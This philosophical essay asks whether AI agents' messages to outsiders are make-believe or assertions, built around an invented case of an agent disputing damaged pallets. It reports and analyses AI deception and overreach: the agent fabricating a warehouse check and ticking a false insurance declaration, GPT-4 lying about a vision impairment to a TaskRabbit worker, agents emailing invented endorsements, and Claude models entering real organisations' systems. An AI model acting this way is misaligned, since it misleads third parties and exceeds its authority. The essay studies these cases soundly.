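# Whether messages that AI agents send to outsiders are make-believe, assertions or representations

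## AI agents that write to outsiders, and the question they raise

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or filing forms, with little step-by-step direction. A chatbot replies to the person who typed the question, but an agent often writes to someone else, such as a supplier or an insurer, who didn't start a chat and may not know that software wrote the message. Philosophers have argued for some years about how to understand chatbot text, and one well-known answer is that people who converse with a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe. It is less clear whether that answer also fits a stranger who opens an agent's email. The question matters most when the email contains something false.

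Definitions of "agent" vary. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four conditions in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty widely used products. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, and it must pursue a broad goal through smaller ones, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without help. It must also be able to change things in its surroundings, whereas a chatbot only converses, and cope with vague instructions. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together, draws a similar line in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It classes a system that only looks things up as an assistant, and one that uses what it finds to plan and carry out a task of several steps as an agent.

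Agents' text reaches outsiders by several routes. Of the thirteen business-workflow agents in the index, eight act by updating customer records and the like. All five browser agents click and type on web pages. Some business agents start when a new email arrives and run with no human involved, and six of the thirty products support a protocol for messages between agents. Recipients may get no warning that they are dealing with AI. For 21 of the thirty products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders this by default, though the agents may still do so. Six products present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. These counts are from the end of 2025.

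An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The *deployer* is whoever puts the agent into use and sets its permissions. These are often the same, but when a bank's agent disputes a card payment for a customer, the customer is the principal and the bank is the deployer. A *third party* is someone who receives an agent's output but neither set its task nor opened a chat with it. Usually another company made the model, and it and the deployer may know little about each other's part. As Staufer and colleagues point out, a business that builds an agent on a ready-made platform cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the platform's provider cannot foresee every way its customers will use it.

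AI agents already write to third parties, and some of what they have sent is false. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, several AI models each have a computer, internet access and an open-ended goal. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts how four Claude models there tried to send about 300 unsolicited emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, and most of the addresses were wrong or made up, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, wrote back to turn down the agents' benefits-screening tool, but later emails to other organisations said it had validated or even adopted the tool. In December 2025 the programmer Rob Pike received an unsolicited thank-you email from the same project, and the software developer Simon Willison reports that Pike did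 not appreciate it.

In commerce, too, agents now negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a trade-press report, and companies are still working out how much authority to give them. So the following example, though invented, is plausible.

### The pallet case

A firm uses an AI agent to handle its deliveries. A manager asks the agent to deal with a consignment of pallets and to get a refund if anything is wrong with them. The agent emails the supplier: "I checked with our warehouse and the pallets arrived damaged." Nobody has checked with the warehouse, and the agent has received no report from it.

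The agent then opens the insurer's website, fills in a claim form, and ticks the box beside a declaration that the details are true. The supplier has an agent of its own for handling refunds, and the two systems exchange messages until they agree a date for the money. Finally the firm's agent tells the manager that everything is done. (Such a message, to the effect that the agent has finished a task or a step in it, is a *completion report*.)

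Here the firm is both principal and deployer. The supplier and the insurer are third parties; the manager, who set the task, is not.

The sentence in the email contains two claims, that the pallets are crushed and that someone inspected them. If the pallets really are crushed, the first claim is true by luck, but the supplier's clerk has still been misinformed about how anyone knows it. The false claim may be the one that persuades her, since a complaint based on an inspection deserves more credit than one based on nothing.

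The other outputs are less like ordinary statements. The tick on the form contains no words, but it has consequences under the insurer's procedure. The parties either keep to a refund date or they don't, so it isn't true or false in the way a report about pallets is. The reader of the completion report knows that software produced it. All four outputs rest on the same invented check, but a single verdict is unlikely to fit them all equally well.

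Staufer and colleagues use words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computational processes, without suggesting that the system has intentions. "Tells" and "agrees" are the same kind of shorthand in the pallet case. Taking them literally would settle half of the philosophical dispute in advance.

### Meaning something and doing something

The dispute depends on a distinction that the philosopher J. L. Austin drew in lectures published in 1962. A *locutionary* act is uttering certain words, with certain meanings, in a certain grammatical construction. An *illocutionary* act is what a speaker does in uttering them, such as asserting, asking, warning or ordering. Austin separated both from the *perlocutionary* act, which is producing an effect on the hearer, such as persuading or frightening her.

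A speaker can use the same words to perform different speech acts, or none. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence has its usual meaning and the speaker understands it, but she has not claimed anything about Chad. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed something similar when a sentence is part of a longer one. Someone who writes "if the pallets arrived damaged, we will want a refund" has not claimed that the pallets did arrive damaged.

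Assertion is the illocutionary act that matters most for the email. To assert something is to put it forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines it as claiming that something is the case, and "stating" is a near synonym. This definition is enough to start with, but it isn't a theory. A guess also puts something forward as true, though more weakly, and philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. They also disagree about whether assertion needs an audience. Austin thought that nobody has warned you unless you heard the warning, but *Assertion* suggests that asserting may not work like this. Suppose Bill says that the station is closed, not noticing that Lisa has left the room. He hasn't told Lisa, but he seems to have asserted it. Whether assertion needs an audience will matter for messages that only another machine receives.

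An assertion can be false without being a lie, and a true assertion can still be dishonest. So the fact that nobody checked the warehouse does not show which act, if any, took place when the email was sent.

### Make-believe, assertion and who answers

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) defends the view that the text a chatbot produces is literally meaningless. On this view, the text has meaning only within a game of make-believe in which the reader imagines a speaker behind it, much as a child imagines that a doll is a baby.

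In Austin's terms, fictionalism is a more radical claim than a denial that chatbots assert, because on that view the words have no literal meaning. One could grant that the words in the pallet email have their usual English meaning and still say that nobody asserted them, as with the microphone.

The pallet case is difficult because its reader is unlike Mallory's typical users, who know what they are dealing with. A customer who buys tickets through an automated system can go along with the fiction of a conversation, without believing in it, to get the tickets. The supplier's clerk opens a complaint with the firm's name at the bottom, among forty other emails. She has not set out to imagine anything. She probably forms a belief about some pallets, and may approve a refund because of it.

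Mallory does allow for readers like the clerk. He grants that a person arguing with a bot on Twitter would be right to deny that they were engaged in make-believe, and he says that people who believe they are talking to a person when they are talking to a bot are in error. He treats these cases as exceptions, but they may well be the rule among people who receive agents' emails. He also restricts the theory to chatbots that existed when he wrote, though his working definition, any technology designed to generate speech or text in an existing language, would include the firm's agent. If the clerk is not engaged in make-believe, the rival *delusion thesis*, on which people who take machine text as speech are simply mistaken, seems to apply to her instead. But that does not seem quite right either, because although she is mistaken if she thinks a person typed the email, it is much less clear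 that she is mistaken in thinking that the firm has complained to her.

It helps to ask separately whether an AI agent's output is make-believe, whether it is an assertion, and who is responsible for it if it is false. These questions are easy to confuse because a human colleague who sends an ordinary email means what she says, asserts it and is responsible for it. When an agent sends the email, answering one of the questions no longer settles the others.

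Even if the clerk is not engaged in make-believe, it may be that no one has asserted anything to her. Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence about N'djamena in the sand. A passer-by who read it and believed it would not be pretending, but the ants would have asserted nothing. The clerk may be in the same position as the passer-by. Philosophers disagree about whether she is, and about how common it is to think that chatbots make assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) cites nine works, from 2010 onwards, to support its remark that many authors think they do. Williams and Bayne, writing a few months earlier, report that few theorists have endorsed the idea.

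Make-believe on the reader's part would not excuse the sender either. A shop door might have a cartoon bear on it, with a speech bubble that reads "We close at six." Customers who read this are imagining that a bear is talking, if anyone is. The shop has still told them its hours, and they can fairly complain if they find it locked at five. The manager in the pallet case might be in a similar position. He may have given the agent a name and chat with it as if it were a colleague, knowing that it isn't one, and still close the file because he has read that everything is done.

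Even if the email is not an assertion by anybody, someone may have to answer for it. Nobody thinks that a petrol pump asserts how many litres it has delivered, but the owner of the filling station is still responsible if the display is wrong. Regulators take the same approach to AI agents, and it does not require a view on whether software can assert. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published in March, makes a business responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This guidance concerns dealings with consumers, so it does not cover the pallet email, which went from one business to another. The DRCF paper says more generally that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the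 law. In October the same regulators followed that paper with DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement that covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

If the email is an assertion, it is still unclear who is making it, and telling the clerk that an AI wrote it would not settle this. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes a September 2026 email from an agent called Christopher, which said it was an AI and offered to write him a marketing memo for a fee. He still could not tell whether a person was using software to contact him or the software had approached him on someone's behalf, and he wondered who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied. One proposal is that the principal asserts through the machine, as a father might through a child he sends to the shop with a request. Williams and Bayne object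 that a typical chatbot conversation has no clear candidate for the principal. In the pallet case, the firm is a candidate. But nobody at the firm believed that the warehouse had reported damage, or intended to say so, and the manager learned of the email, if at all, only after it had been sent.

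## When readers are playing make-believe and when they are not

Fictionalism about chatbots takes its notion of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who developed it for novels, paintings and children's games in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). Walton's notion is more exact than the everyday one, so it gives a better test of whether readers are playing make-believe. In everyday English, "make-believe" can cover almost any way of going along with something, so the supplier's clerk might count as playing.

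### Props and prescriptions to imagine

Walton calls something *fictional* when the players of some game are supposed to imagine it. If children agree that the living-room floor is lava, it is fictional that the floor is lava, and a child who walks across it is playing badly, even if she does so because she correctly believes it is carpet. Fiction guides imagining roughly as truth guides belief. But Mallory says that a fictional truth is no more a kind of truth than a fake Breughel is a kind of Breughel.

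A *prop* is an object whose real features determine what the players are supposed to imagine. If the doll is lying face down in the bath, then in the game the baby is face down in the bath, even if none of the players has noticed yet. A prop doesn't have to be made for the purpose. In Mallory's example, an actor could stab Caesar with a banana, whatever the banana farmer intended. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which a walker can enjoy even knowing that nobody wrote it.

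Players have to take part, though the requirement is modest. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) treats chatbots as fictional characters and cites Walton's minimal condition, which is that a participant considers herself subject to the rules of the game. The game can be private, with rules that only one person recognises.

Children who stand on cushions and pretend the carpet is lava are interested in the carpet only for its part in the game. Walton calls such a game *content-oriented*. In a *prop-oriented* game, people use the imagining to learn or say something about real things. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener pictures Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks that exchanges with chatbots are often like this. The user imagines a speaker in order to find out something real,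 such as when a film starts.

### Why chatbot text might need a fiction

Mallory turns to make-believe to explain how people can learn things from chatbots when the leading theories of how words get their meaning seem to imply that chatbot text has no meaning. He gives three arguments to that effect.

On many accounts, a name refers to a city because a causal chain of speakers links each use of the name to the people who first used it for that city. Mallory admits that philosophers seldom explain why a system trained on human text would fall outside these chains. One possible answer, which he draws from David Kaplan, is that every link has to be an intentional repetition of the word, and a machine does not repeat words intentionally.

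The argument from intention goes back to Paul Grice, who explained what a speaker means in terms of what she intends her audience to recognise. If words have meaning only through such intentions, and chatbots have none, then their output means nothing. Stefano Predelli goes further and denies that chatbot output contains words.

Another argument is based on convention. David Lewis held that people follow a convention only if they could do otherwise, so driving on the left can be a convention but a heart's pumping blood can't. On this argument, a bot that can only do what its programming dictates isn't following the conventions of English. Bernard Williams similarly held that someone can assert sincerely only if she could also choose to assert insincerely, which requires a will.

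None of these arguments depends on how a particular system works, and Mallory accepts their conclusion. But he also thinks an adequate account has to describe how people really treat chatbots and allow that people can learn from them, and calling the text mere marks on a screen does neither.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that a lack of intentions makes a chatbot's output meaningless. They agree that chatbots probably lack the intentions Grice had in mind, but think that people also produce meaningful sentences without the matching intention. Suppose a doctor writes the text message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind a child about a school test, but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse is wrong about what the doctor meant, but it would be bizarre to say that the sentence only seemed to have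 a meaning. They hold that a sentence is meaningful if it consists of conventional forms with the right sort of history, even if whatever produced it meant nothing by it.

If the pallet email has no literal meaning, and the clerk is not playing a game in which it has a fictional one, then the sentence about the warehouse isn't false, because it has no content that could be false. A fictionalist can reply that the clerk's *belief* is false, and that she got it by misreading some marks, like a walker who takes the cracks in the rock for a warning notice. That reply is coherent, but the fictionalist still can't make the most natural complaint about the email, which is that it is untrue.

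Stone and Stojnić point out that critics of chatbots rely on this kind of complaint all the time. In an exchange she published in June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had linked to. ChatGPT replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who calls those quotations fabricated has already taken ChatGPT's words at their ordinary meaning.

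Their objection seems right, but a fictionalist can accept that the sentences mean what they usually mean and still hold that the *speaker* is imaginary. This weaker version is easier to defend than Mallory's, and whether it applies to the clerk doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

### The secretary and the calculator

The argument for the delusion thesis is that bot text is meaningless, people ascribe meaning to it, and so people are deluded. Mallory accepts that the text is meaningless, but he thinks that people can ascribe meaning to it in imagination, without holding a false belief.

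Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s as a parody of a psychotherapist. It turned the patient's own statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a brief encounter with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory argues that if she had been deluded, she would presumably also have thought that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it took a special interest in her private affairs. She might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was absorbed the way a theatregoer is, and didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about personal matters. He acknowledges that, unlike Weizenbaum, he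 was not there.

Mallory distinguishes believing something from imagining it by looking for the other beliefs, worries and plans that a real belief brings with it. By that measure, many present-day users are imagining. People have few qualms about rebooting a chatbot or wiping its memory, and don't worry that it is bored while they are away, according to an article in Neuroscience News. Voinea and colleagues collect users' own accounts. One user of a bot that imitated someone who had died wanted "to pretend it was really him". A woman who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, though his effects on her life were. These people chose an artificial companion and then discussed it with a researcher or a journalist, so they may well have thought more than most users about the difference between pretending and believing.

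Mallory also argues that people either literally believe chatbots are agents or only make-believe it. Literal belief would be a delusion of perhaps unprecedented size, so he finds make-believe more plausible, other things being equal. This is a fair argument against literal belief, but some people may do neither. Someone buying a train ticket from an automated system may type whatever gets her the ticket, as she would press the buttons on a vending machine, without believing in a speaker or imagining one.

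Mallory uses the pocket calculator to argue that make-believe can produce knowledge. A calculator has no grasp of numerals, but nobody can use one without reading its display as numbers. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes users as asking the calculator questions, which it answers. Mallory takes this as a small game of make-believe, in which the user's purpose sets the rules. A user who wanted to know which words the display can spell upside down would give the same marks a different meaning. Users can trust the sums because the outputs reliably match the right answers. People can also play make-believe with a Ouija board, but its messages don't reliably match anything.

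If this is make-believe, people engage in it constantly without noticing. That helps Mallory's case, because hardly anyone who asks a phone about film times would call it a game. It also lets a fictionalist argue that the clerk is engaging in make-believe after all.

### Apologies, and what pretending is good for

Even when readers are willing to play make-believe, the theory fits some outputs better than others. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) accept for the sake of argument that make-believe works for statements. A friend might tell you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, and you can follow the directions without thinking there is a hunter in the sky. The pretence is useful because it leads you to something real. Similarly, a user who treats a chatbot's output as a claim can then ask whether the claim is true.

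Apologies are different. Suppose the supplier replies that the pallets left in perfect condition, and the firm's agent answers, "I'm so sorry, I should have checked." The clerk could imagine that somebody feels regret and has resolved to do better, but she would learn only about an imaginary character. A speaker apologises by taking responsibility and committing herself to change, and according to Magnus and colleagues, a chatbot can do neither. They compare its apologies to the recorded message that a bank plays to callers on hold. But they allow that people could learn how serious a mistake was from a system's apologies if it apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had been right.

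Promises are probably like apologies in this respect. If the agent writes that the firm will return the pallets by Friday, the supplier wants to be able to hold someone to that, and can't if the promise is only imagined.

Friend and Goffin (2025) conclude in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* that the make-believe approach offers insights into how people deal with systems that imitate empathy, but does not resolve the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency, exploitation and loss of autonomy. They write about companionship, but a similar caution applies to the manager in the pallet case, who may know that he is only pretending to have a colleague and still be worse off for closing the file.

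### The escape argument

The clerk differs from all these users because she didn't start anything. The argument that fictionalism leaves her out can go by the name of the *escape argument*, since it concludes that the email has escaped the fiction:

1. Text is fictional speech only for someone who uses it as a prop.
2. Someone who uses it as a prop imagines that somebody is speaking to her, and does not believe it.
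3. The supplier's clerk believes that somebody is speaking to her, and acts on that belief.
4. So for the clerk there is no game, and the email is not fictional speech.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each of them needs some repair.

The claim about props comes from the banana example. If only use turns an object into a prop, then an object that nobody uses in a game isn't a prop. Stories make this hard to accept. Eagle, in *Telling Tales* (2007), observes that the sentences of a novel could make up a biography without changing their meaning, and that a child who doesn't yet understand storytelling may take a story for a report. It is still a story even if the child makes that mistake. Mallory likewise says that people sometimes read fiction believing it is non-fiction. So a text can be fictional even when its reader isn't playing make-believe.

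In such cases, an established practice makes the story fictional. As Eagle describes it, teller and hearer pretend together, and hearers don't blame the teller for saying things she doesn't know to be true. A parent can correct the child by explaining that it was only a story, but it would be false to tell the clerk that the firm's complaints are stories, because the firm wants a refund. The premise should be that text is fictional speech for a reader only if she uses it as a prop or it belongs to a practice that treats it as one. The pallet email currently meets neither condition.

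People can believe what they imagine. Someone reading a historical novel may imagine that Napoleon invaded Russia while knowing that he did. The premise that people disbelieve what they imagine is safer if limited to the speaker of machine-made text, because the contrast between make-believe and delusion depends on users not believing in that speaker. A user who believed there was a speaker might also imagine one, but the imagining would no longer explain what she did.

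Whether the clerk is playing make-believe depends on whether she believes that somebody is addressing her. Her belief that the pallets are damaged doesn't settle this, since prop-oriented games are meant to produce real beliefs. The refund alone doesn't settle it either, because ticket buyers also act on what they read. Mallory's own test is whether a reader has the attitudes that go with belief, and the clerk would have them. If she found out that nobody had looked at the pallets, she would feel misled. She might phone the firm and ask for whoever did the inspection, and she would keep the email in case of a dispute. Weizenbaum's secretary showed no sign of equivalent attitudes.

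Magnus and colleagues suggest another test, which is how people respond when challenged. People who navigate by Orion's belt are not thinking about fiction, but they will admit that the belt is a fiction if someone challenges them. The clerk would instead say she assumed that the firm had checked its pallets.

The "somebody" she believes in could be a person at a keyboard or the firm itself. If she thinks a person typed the email, she is wrong. Many clerks have read thousands of form letters and so would have no opinion about whether a person typed it. They would approve the refund because they believed the firm was complaining. If she holds either belief, she is not playing make-believe.

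Mallory could accept all of this, since he already grants that someone arguing with a bot on Twitter is mistaken and not playing. He set out to show only that delusion is neither necessary nor normal. So the escape argument doesn't refute him, but extends his exception to a kind of text he wasn't discussing. The exception doesn't fit perfectly, because the person on Twitter believes in an opponent who holds the opinions on the screen and who may not exist, while the clerk correctly believes there is a firm behind the email. That firm set the agent to work and will receive the refund.

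### Doubters, players and forwarders

Some readers fall between the secretary and the clerk. Suppose the clerk suspects that a bot wrote the email but isn't sure. Mallory compares this state to doubt about whether a banknote is counterfeit, and notes that suspending judgment may limit what one can do with the object. The clerk might ask for photographs before paying, for example. She doesn't believe that the firm has inspected anything, so the escape argument as stated doesn't apply to her. But she isn't playing make-believe either, because doubt puts a reader outside the game just as belief in the speaker does. Similarly, someone who holds a doubtful banknote up to the light isn't pretending that it is money.

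The ticket buyer goes along with the fiction of a conversation while spending real money. Whether such a purchase binds anyone is a legal question that her imagining doesn't affect. She also comes away with a belief about when her train leaves, so Mallory has to explain how people can learn facts from a fiction. If she tells a friend "Siri says the film is on at 8pm," her sentence is literally false on his view, because Siri says things only in the fiction. The friend still learns when the film starts. Mallory points to theories on which the hearer sets aside the false assumption that Siri speaks and keeps the answer to the question that interested them both. He calls this exporting a claim from the fiction.

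Exporting a statement from the game to the real world is harmless when the game is a reliable guide to the world on that point. Suppose the manager chats with his agent as though it were a colleague. The agent reports that the warehouse confirmed the damage, and he pastes the sentence into an email to the insurer. He may have been playing make-believe when he read it, but the insurer's assessor, who doesn't know about the game, reads it as an ordinary statement from a manager.

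Ruyant's version of fictionalism, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* (2025), allows for this. He argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, rather than representing the world directly, and that people mostly use them to generate fictitious examples of such text. But these fictions can be "performative when appropriated by humans", even if the words stay the same, and the manager has appropriated one. Eagle similarly argues that a student can quote a line from a novel to continue the story, to discuss the book or to illustrate a remark about real life, and the line has the same meaning each time.

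*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a paper on whether text-trained models track the truth, points out that a piece of machine text can be the right move in a game of make-believe, be untrue of the real world, and still do its job as a text. The sentence about the warehouse fits that description well. A competent colleague in the manager's game would report it, nobody inspected anything, and the insurer may pay out because of it. The paper also notes Ruyant's own caveat that his view holds only to the extent that direct inputs from the world don't train the system. An agent trained with rewards for real deliveries and real refunds would therefore be a less clear case than a model trained on text alone.

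In the manager's case, a player lets the text out. The sender can also be the only one pretending. Suppose a trainee practises writing complaints about invented shipments and sends one to a real supplier by mistake. The supplier isn't part of the pretence, and nothing in the letter reveals it. Something comparable has happened with AI agents. Anthropic reported in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that Claude models had gained access to real outside organisations' systems during exercises that the models' instructions described as a simulation.

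Some accounts of language models place the pretence in the model, so it helps to distinguish one-sided pretence from fictionalism. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a "zoo of positions" on which these systems merely play the role of agents and perform no genuine, intentional actions. If that is true of the firm's agent, and it is playing a conscientious logistics clerk, this might bear on whether the agent lied, but it doesn't make the supplier's clerk an audience. Eagle describes storytelling as a *joint* pretence, so when only the sender pretends, the message is a hoax or a mistake rather than a story.

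### What a fictionalist can answer

A fictionalist can reply that people who open a chatbot are usually playing make-believe, while outsiders who receive its text without knowing a chatbot wrote it are usually mistaken. This reply is economical because it needs no third description, and it is close to what Mallory himself says.

It is hard to say what the clerk's error is. Her belief that the warehouse checked the pallets is false, and so is any belief that a person typed the email, but her belief that the firm would like a refund may well be true. The reply works only if her belief that the firm has *told* her something is also false, and the theory of make-believe doesn't show that it is. That would take a separate argument about whether a message outside every game is an assertion.

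A better reply is that people can share a game of make-believe without noticing. Magnus and colleagues say that a user needn't consciously pretend anything about the chatbot, and Mallory makes the same point with the example of a calculator. Business correspondence may involve many such games. Firms write that they "regret" delays and are "delighted" to announce new prices, and few readers picture a company with feelings. Perhaps the clerk, like everyone who reads company mail, has been imagining a corporate speaker all along, and the agent's email is another prop in that old game.

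This may well be right about phrases like "we regret". But it would be equally true of an email typed by a human employee, since the corporate speaker is no more real there. If an employee invents a warehouse check, nobody thinks the invention is harmless because "the firm" is a manner of speaking. So if the clerk is playing this game, a false claim in the agent's email has the same standing as one in any other business letter. The reply keeps the word "fiction" but abandons the distinctive part of fictionalism about chatbots, which was treating machine text differently from human speech. The clerk might also agree, if challenged, that companies have no feelings, but she would hardly agree that the inspection was part of the fiction.

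### Whether a label invites the reader to play

The remaining reply is that disclosure can restore the make-believe. If the pallet email ends with the line "Sent by an AI assistant," the clerk can no longer assume that a person typed it, so she might be in the same position as someone who opens a chatbot.

Fisher's *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025) makes the fullest case for this. He sees an AI agent as a fictional individual and its developers as the storytellers. He argues that developers and deployers should make the fiction explicit to users and must never pass the system off as a real human being. He proposes a convention by which the phrase "AI agent" signifies a fictional individual, and would like laws and regulatory standards to state this. If the convention took hold, the label could work like "Once upon a time". The practice that the pallet email now lacks would then exist,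 and a reader who missed the point would be like the child who mistakes a story for a report.

No such convention exists yet, so for now the label only shows the clerk how the firm produced the email. It isn't an invitation to imagine anything. Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, comes closer to inviting make-believe with its notice that "everything Characters say is made up", but a firm that put the same notice under a refund claim would not expect to get the refund.

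Fisher wouldn't want that notice either. He regards agents as conduits to truth and likens them to historical dramas, which portray real events through pretence. On his view, then, a clerk who followed the label would treat the agent as fictional and take what it writes about the pallets as an attempt at fact. Such a prop-oriented game is possible, but the invented warehouse check would still be a fault in it, like a wrong sum from a calculator, and the clerk could still complain.

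Fisher and Mallory differ on who can start a game of make-believe. Fisher treats the developers as the storytellers, and says that the design of these systems builds in a fiction even when users don't acknowledge it. Mallory holds that an object's role in make-believe depends solely on how people use it. On that view, printing "dagger" on every banana would not make bananas daggers in anyone's game. Likewise, under Walton's minimal condition, the clerk takes part only if she considers herself subject to the rules, and she can decline an invitation to play. She has a refund to decide on, and may read the label much as she reads "This is an automated message" on a bank's letter about her overdraft. She knows that nobody sat down to write that letter, but she still takes it to come from the bank.

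Disclosure has other uses. Magnus and colleagues want designers to make clear that people are dealing with a chatbot, partly so that everyone knows who or what is responsible when it goes wrong. A clerk who sees a complaint labelled as written by an AI may ask for photographs. She would be treating it as less reliable rather than as make-believe.

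## Whether a message outside any make-believe is an assertion

Even if the supplier's clerk isn't playing make-believe when she reads the pallet email, it doesn't follow that the email is an assertion. Someone who says a sentence to test a microphone is neither pretending nor claiming anything. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on language models and Moore's paradox (the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it"), groups quoting, reciting and acting a part with reading aloud, where the only requirement is to say the words on the page. Guessing does commit the speaker to something, but in a different way from asserting.

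So there are at least four other ways to interpret the email. The clerk may be mistaken in taking it as a statement, because nobody stated anything. She may be reading an instrument, as someone reads a clock. The agent may have performed a speech act that falls short of assertion. Or the firm may be making an assertion through the agent.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari explains the comparison with instruments using the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants and indicators. An *informant* tells people things, whereas an *indicator* is something they can learn things from. A reliable clock is an indicator, and so is a colleague who comes in with a wet umbrella and doesn't mention the weather. If the agent is only an indicator, the invented warehouse check is a faulty reading, and the clerk's mistake was to trust an unreliable instrument.

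Writers on AI sometimes pass over these alternatives. *The Polite Liar* (2025) considers a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and lists three acts in Austin's terms: uttering the sentence, asserting it with a claim to knowledge, and leading the user to rely on it. Anyone can observe the utterance and the reliance, but it takes an argument to show that the model asserted anything, and philosophers disagree about whether it did. According to the survey *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), general discussions mostly concern why language models can't perform speech acts at all, or why they may be able to perform only some, namely assertions.

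### Meaningful words that nobody asserts

Stone and Stojnić hold that chatbot sentences have their ordinary meaning, but they don't conclude from this that chatbots make assertions. They treat whether a system's output has a meaning and whether the system has asserted anything as separate questions, and they answer only the first. The doctor's misdirected text message shows that a person's sentence can have its usual meaning without being an assertion, since the doctor hadn't meant to tell the nurse anything.

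Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* reaches a similar position using a finer distinction from Austin. A speaker performs a *phatic* act by uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, even if he doesn't understand them. For example, "Mbwa anabweka" is Swahili for "The dog is barking". Someone who knows only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb can still utter a true sentence by saying it when the dog is barking. To assert that the dog is barking, he would also have to commit himself to it. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts, so their words have their usual meanings, but he takes no position on whether the models can do more.

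On either view, the sentence "I checked with our warehouse" is false whoever "I" refers to, because nobody checked. But we can't tell from its falsity whether anyone asserted it.

### Intending to be believed

On the version of Grice's account that Williams and Bayne apply to chatbots, someone who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it, to recognise that he intends this, and to believe it partly because she recognises this. P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1964 that a person could have all three intentions and still be acting covertly. For example, he might plant evidence knowing that she is watching, while she thinks he doesn't know. Strawson therefore added that the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise the second of these intentions.

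To meet this condition, the firm's agent would have to intend the clerk to believe that the warehouse had reported damage, and to believe this partly because she saw that the agent was trying to inform her.

An early case suggests a limited form of such intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had access to TaskRabbit, a platform for hiring freelance workers. The model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. When the testers prompted the model for its reasoning, it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and added that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model seems to have planned to give an outsider a false belief and then carried out the plan. But the reasoning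 was also generated text, which may not describe what produced the reply, and it contains nothing about what the worker should recognise.

Stone and Stojnić give reasons to doubt that chatbots have the intentions Grice had in mind. Developers tune a chatbot with a reward model, which scores particular texts in particular contexts and isn't guaranteed to consistently favour texts that convey one proposition over another. Intending something also means settling on it and no longer considering conflicting options, and it isn't clear that anything in a chatbot's optimisation corresponds to this.

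Tiehen (2026) goes further in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. He takes a *theory of mind*, the ability to understand what others believe and want, to be a causal theory, so he concludes that language models lack one. Without it, he argues, a system can't form intentions about what a hearer will recognise, and so can't perform speech acts. Language models do fairly well on theory-of-mind tests, but Tiehen thinks they do so by a different mechanism from people, and he points to a form of behaviour that a real theory of mind should produce but the models don't show.

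The causal premise is easier to doubt for agents than for chatbots. Pearl stresses that observing a pattern isn't enough to know what would happen if you intervened. A model that has only read text has only observed, but an agent intervenes and receives the result when it changes a line of a program and runs it again, or rewords an email that got no answer. It may still learn little from these interventions.

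Grice's condition may also be too strict for human assertions. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on crude shortcuts instead of reasoning about each other's minds. And a defendant who says "I wasn't there", knowing that nobody in court will believe him, has surely asserted it, though he can't be intending to convince anyone. So the agent may have asserted something even if it fails Grice's condition. I think the evidence supports at most something like an intention that the clerk believe in the check, as a step towards the refund.

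### Expressing a belief

Other accounts tie assertion to belief. A speaker can assert something she doesn't believe, as liars do, so Williams and Bayne require only that she be *able* to believe or disbelieve it.

Some language models have internal states that function in some ways like beliefs. In experiments that Williams and Bayne describe, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity in the direction they had identified, the models treated false statements as true, and shifting it the other way had the opposite effect. Other researchers are more cautious about calling such states beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief in these models, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

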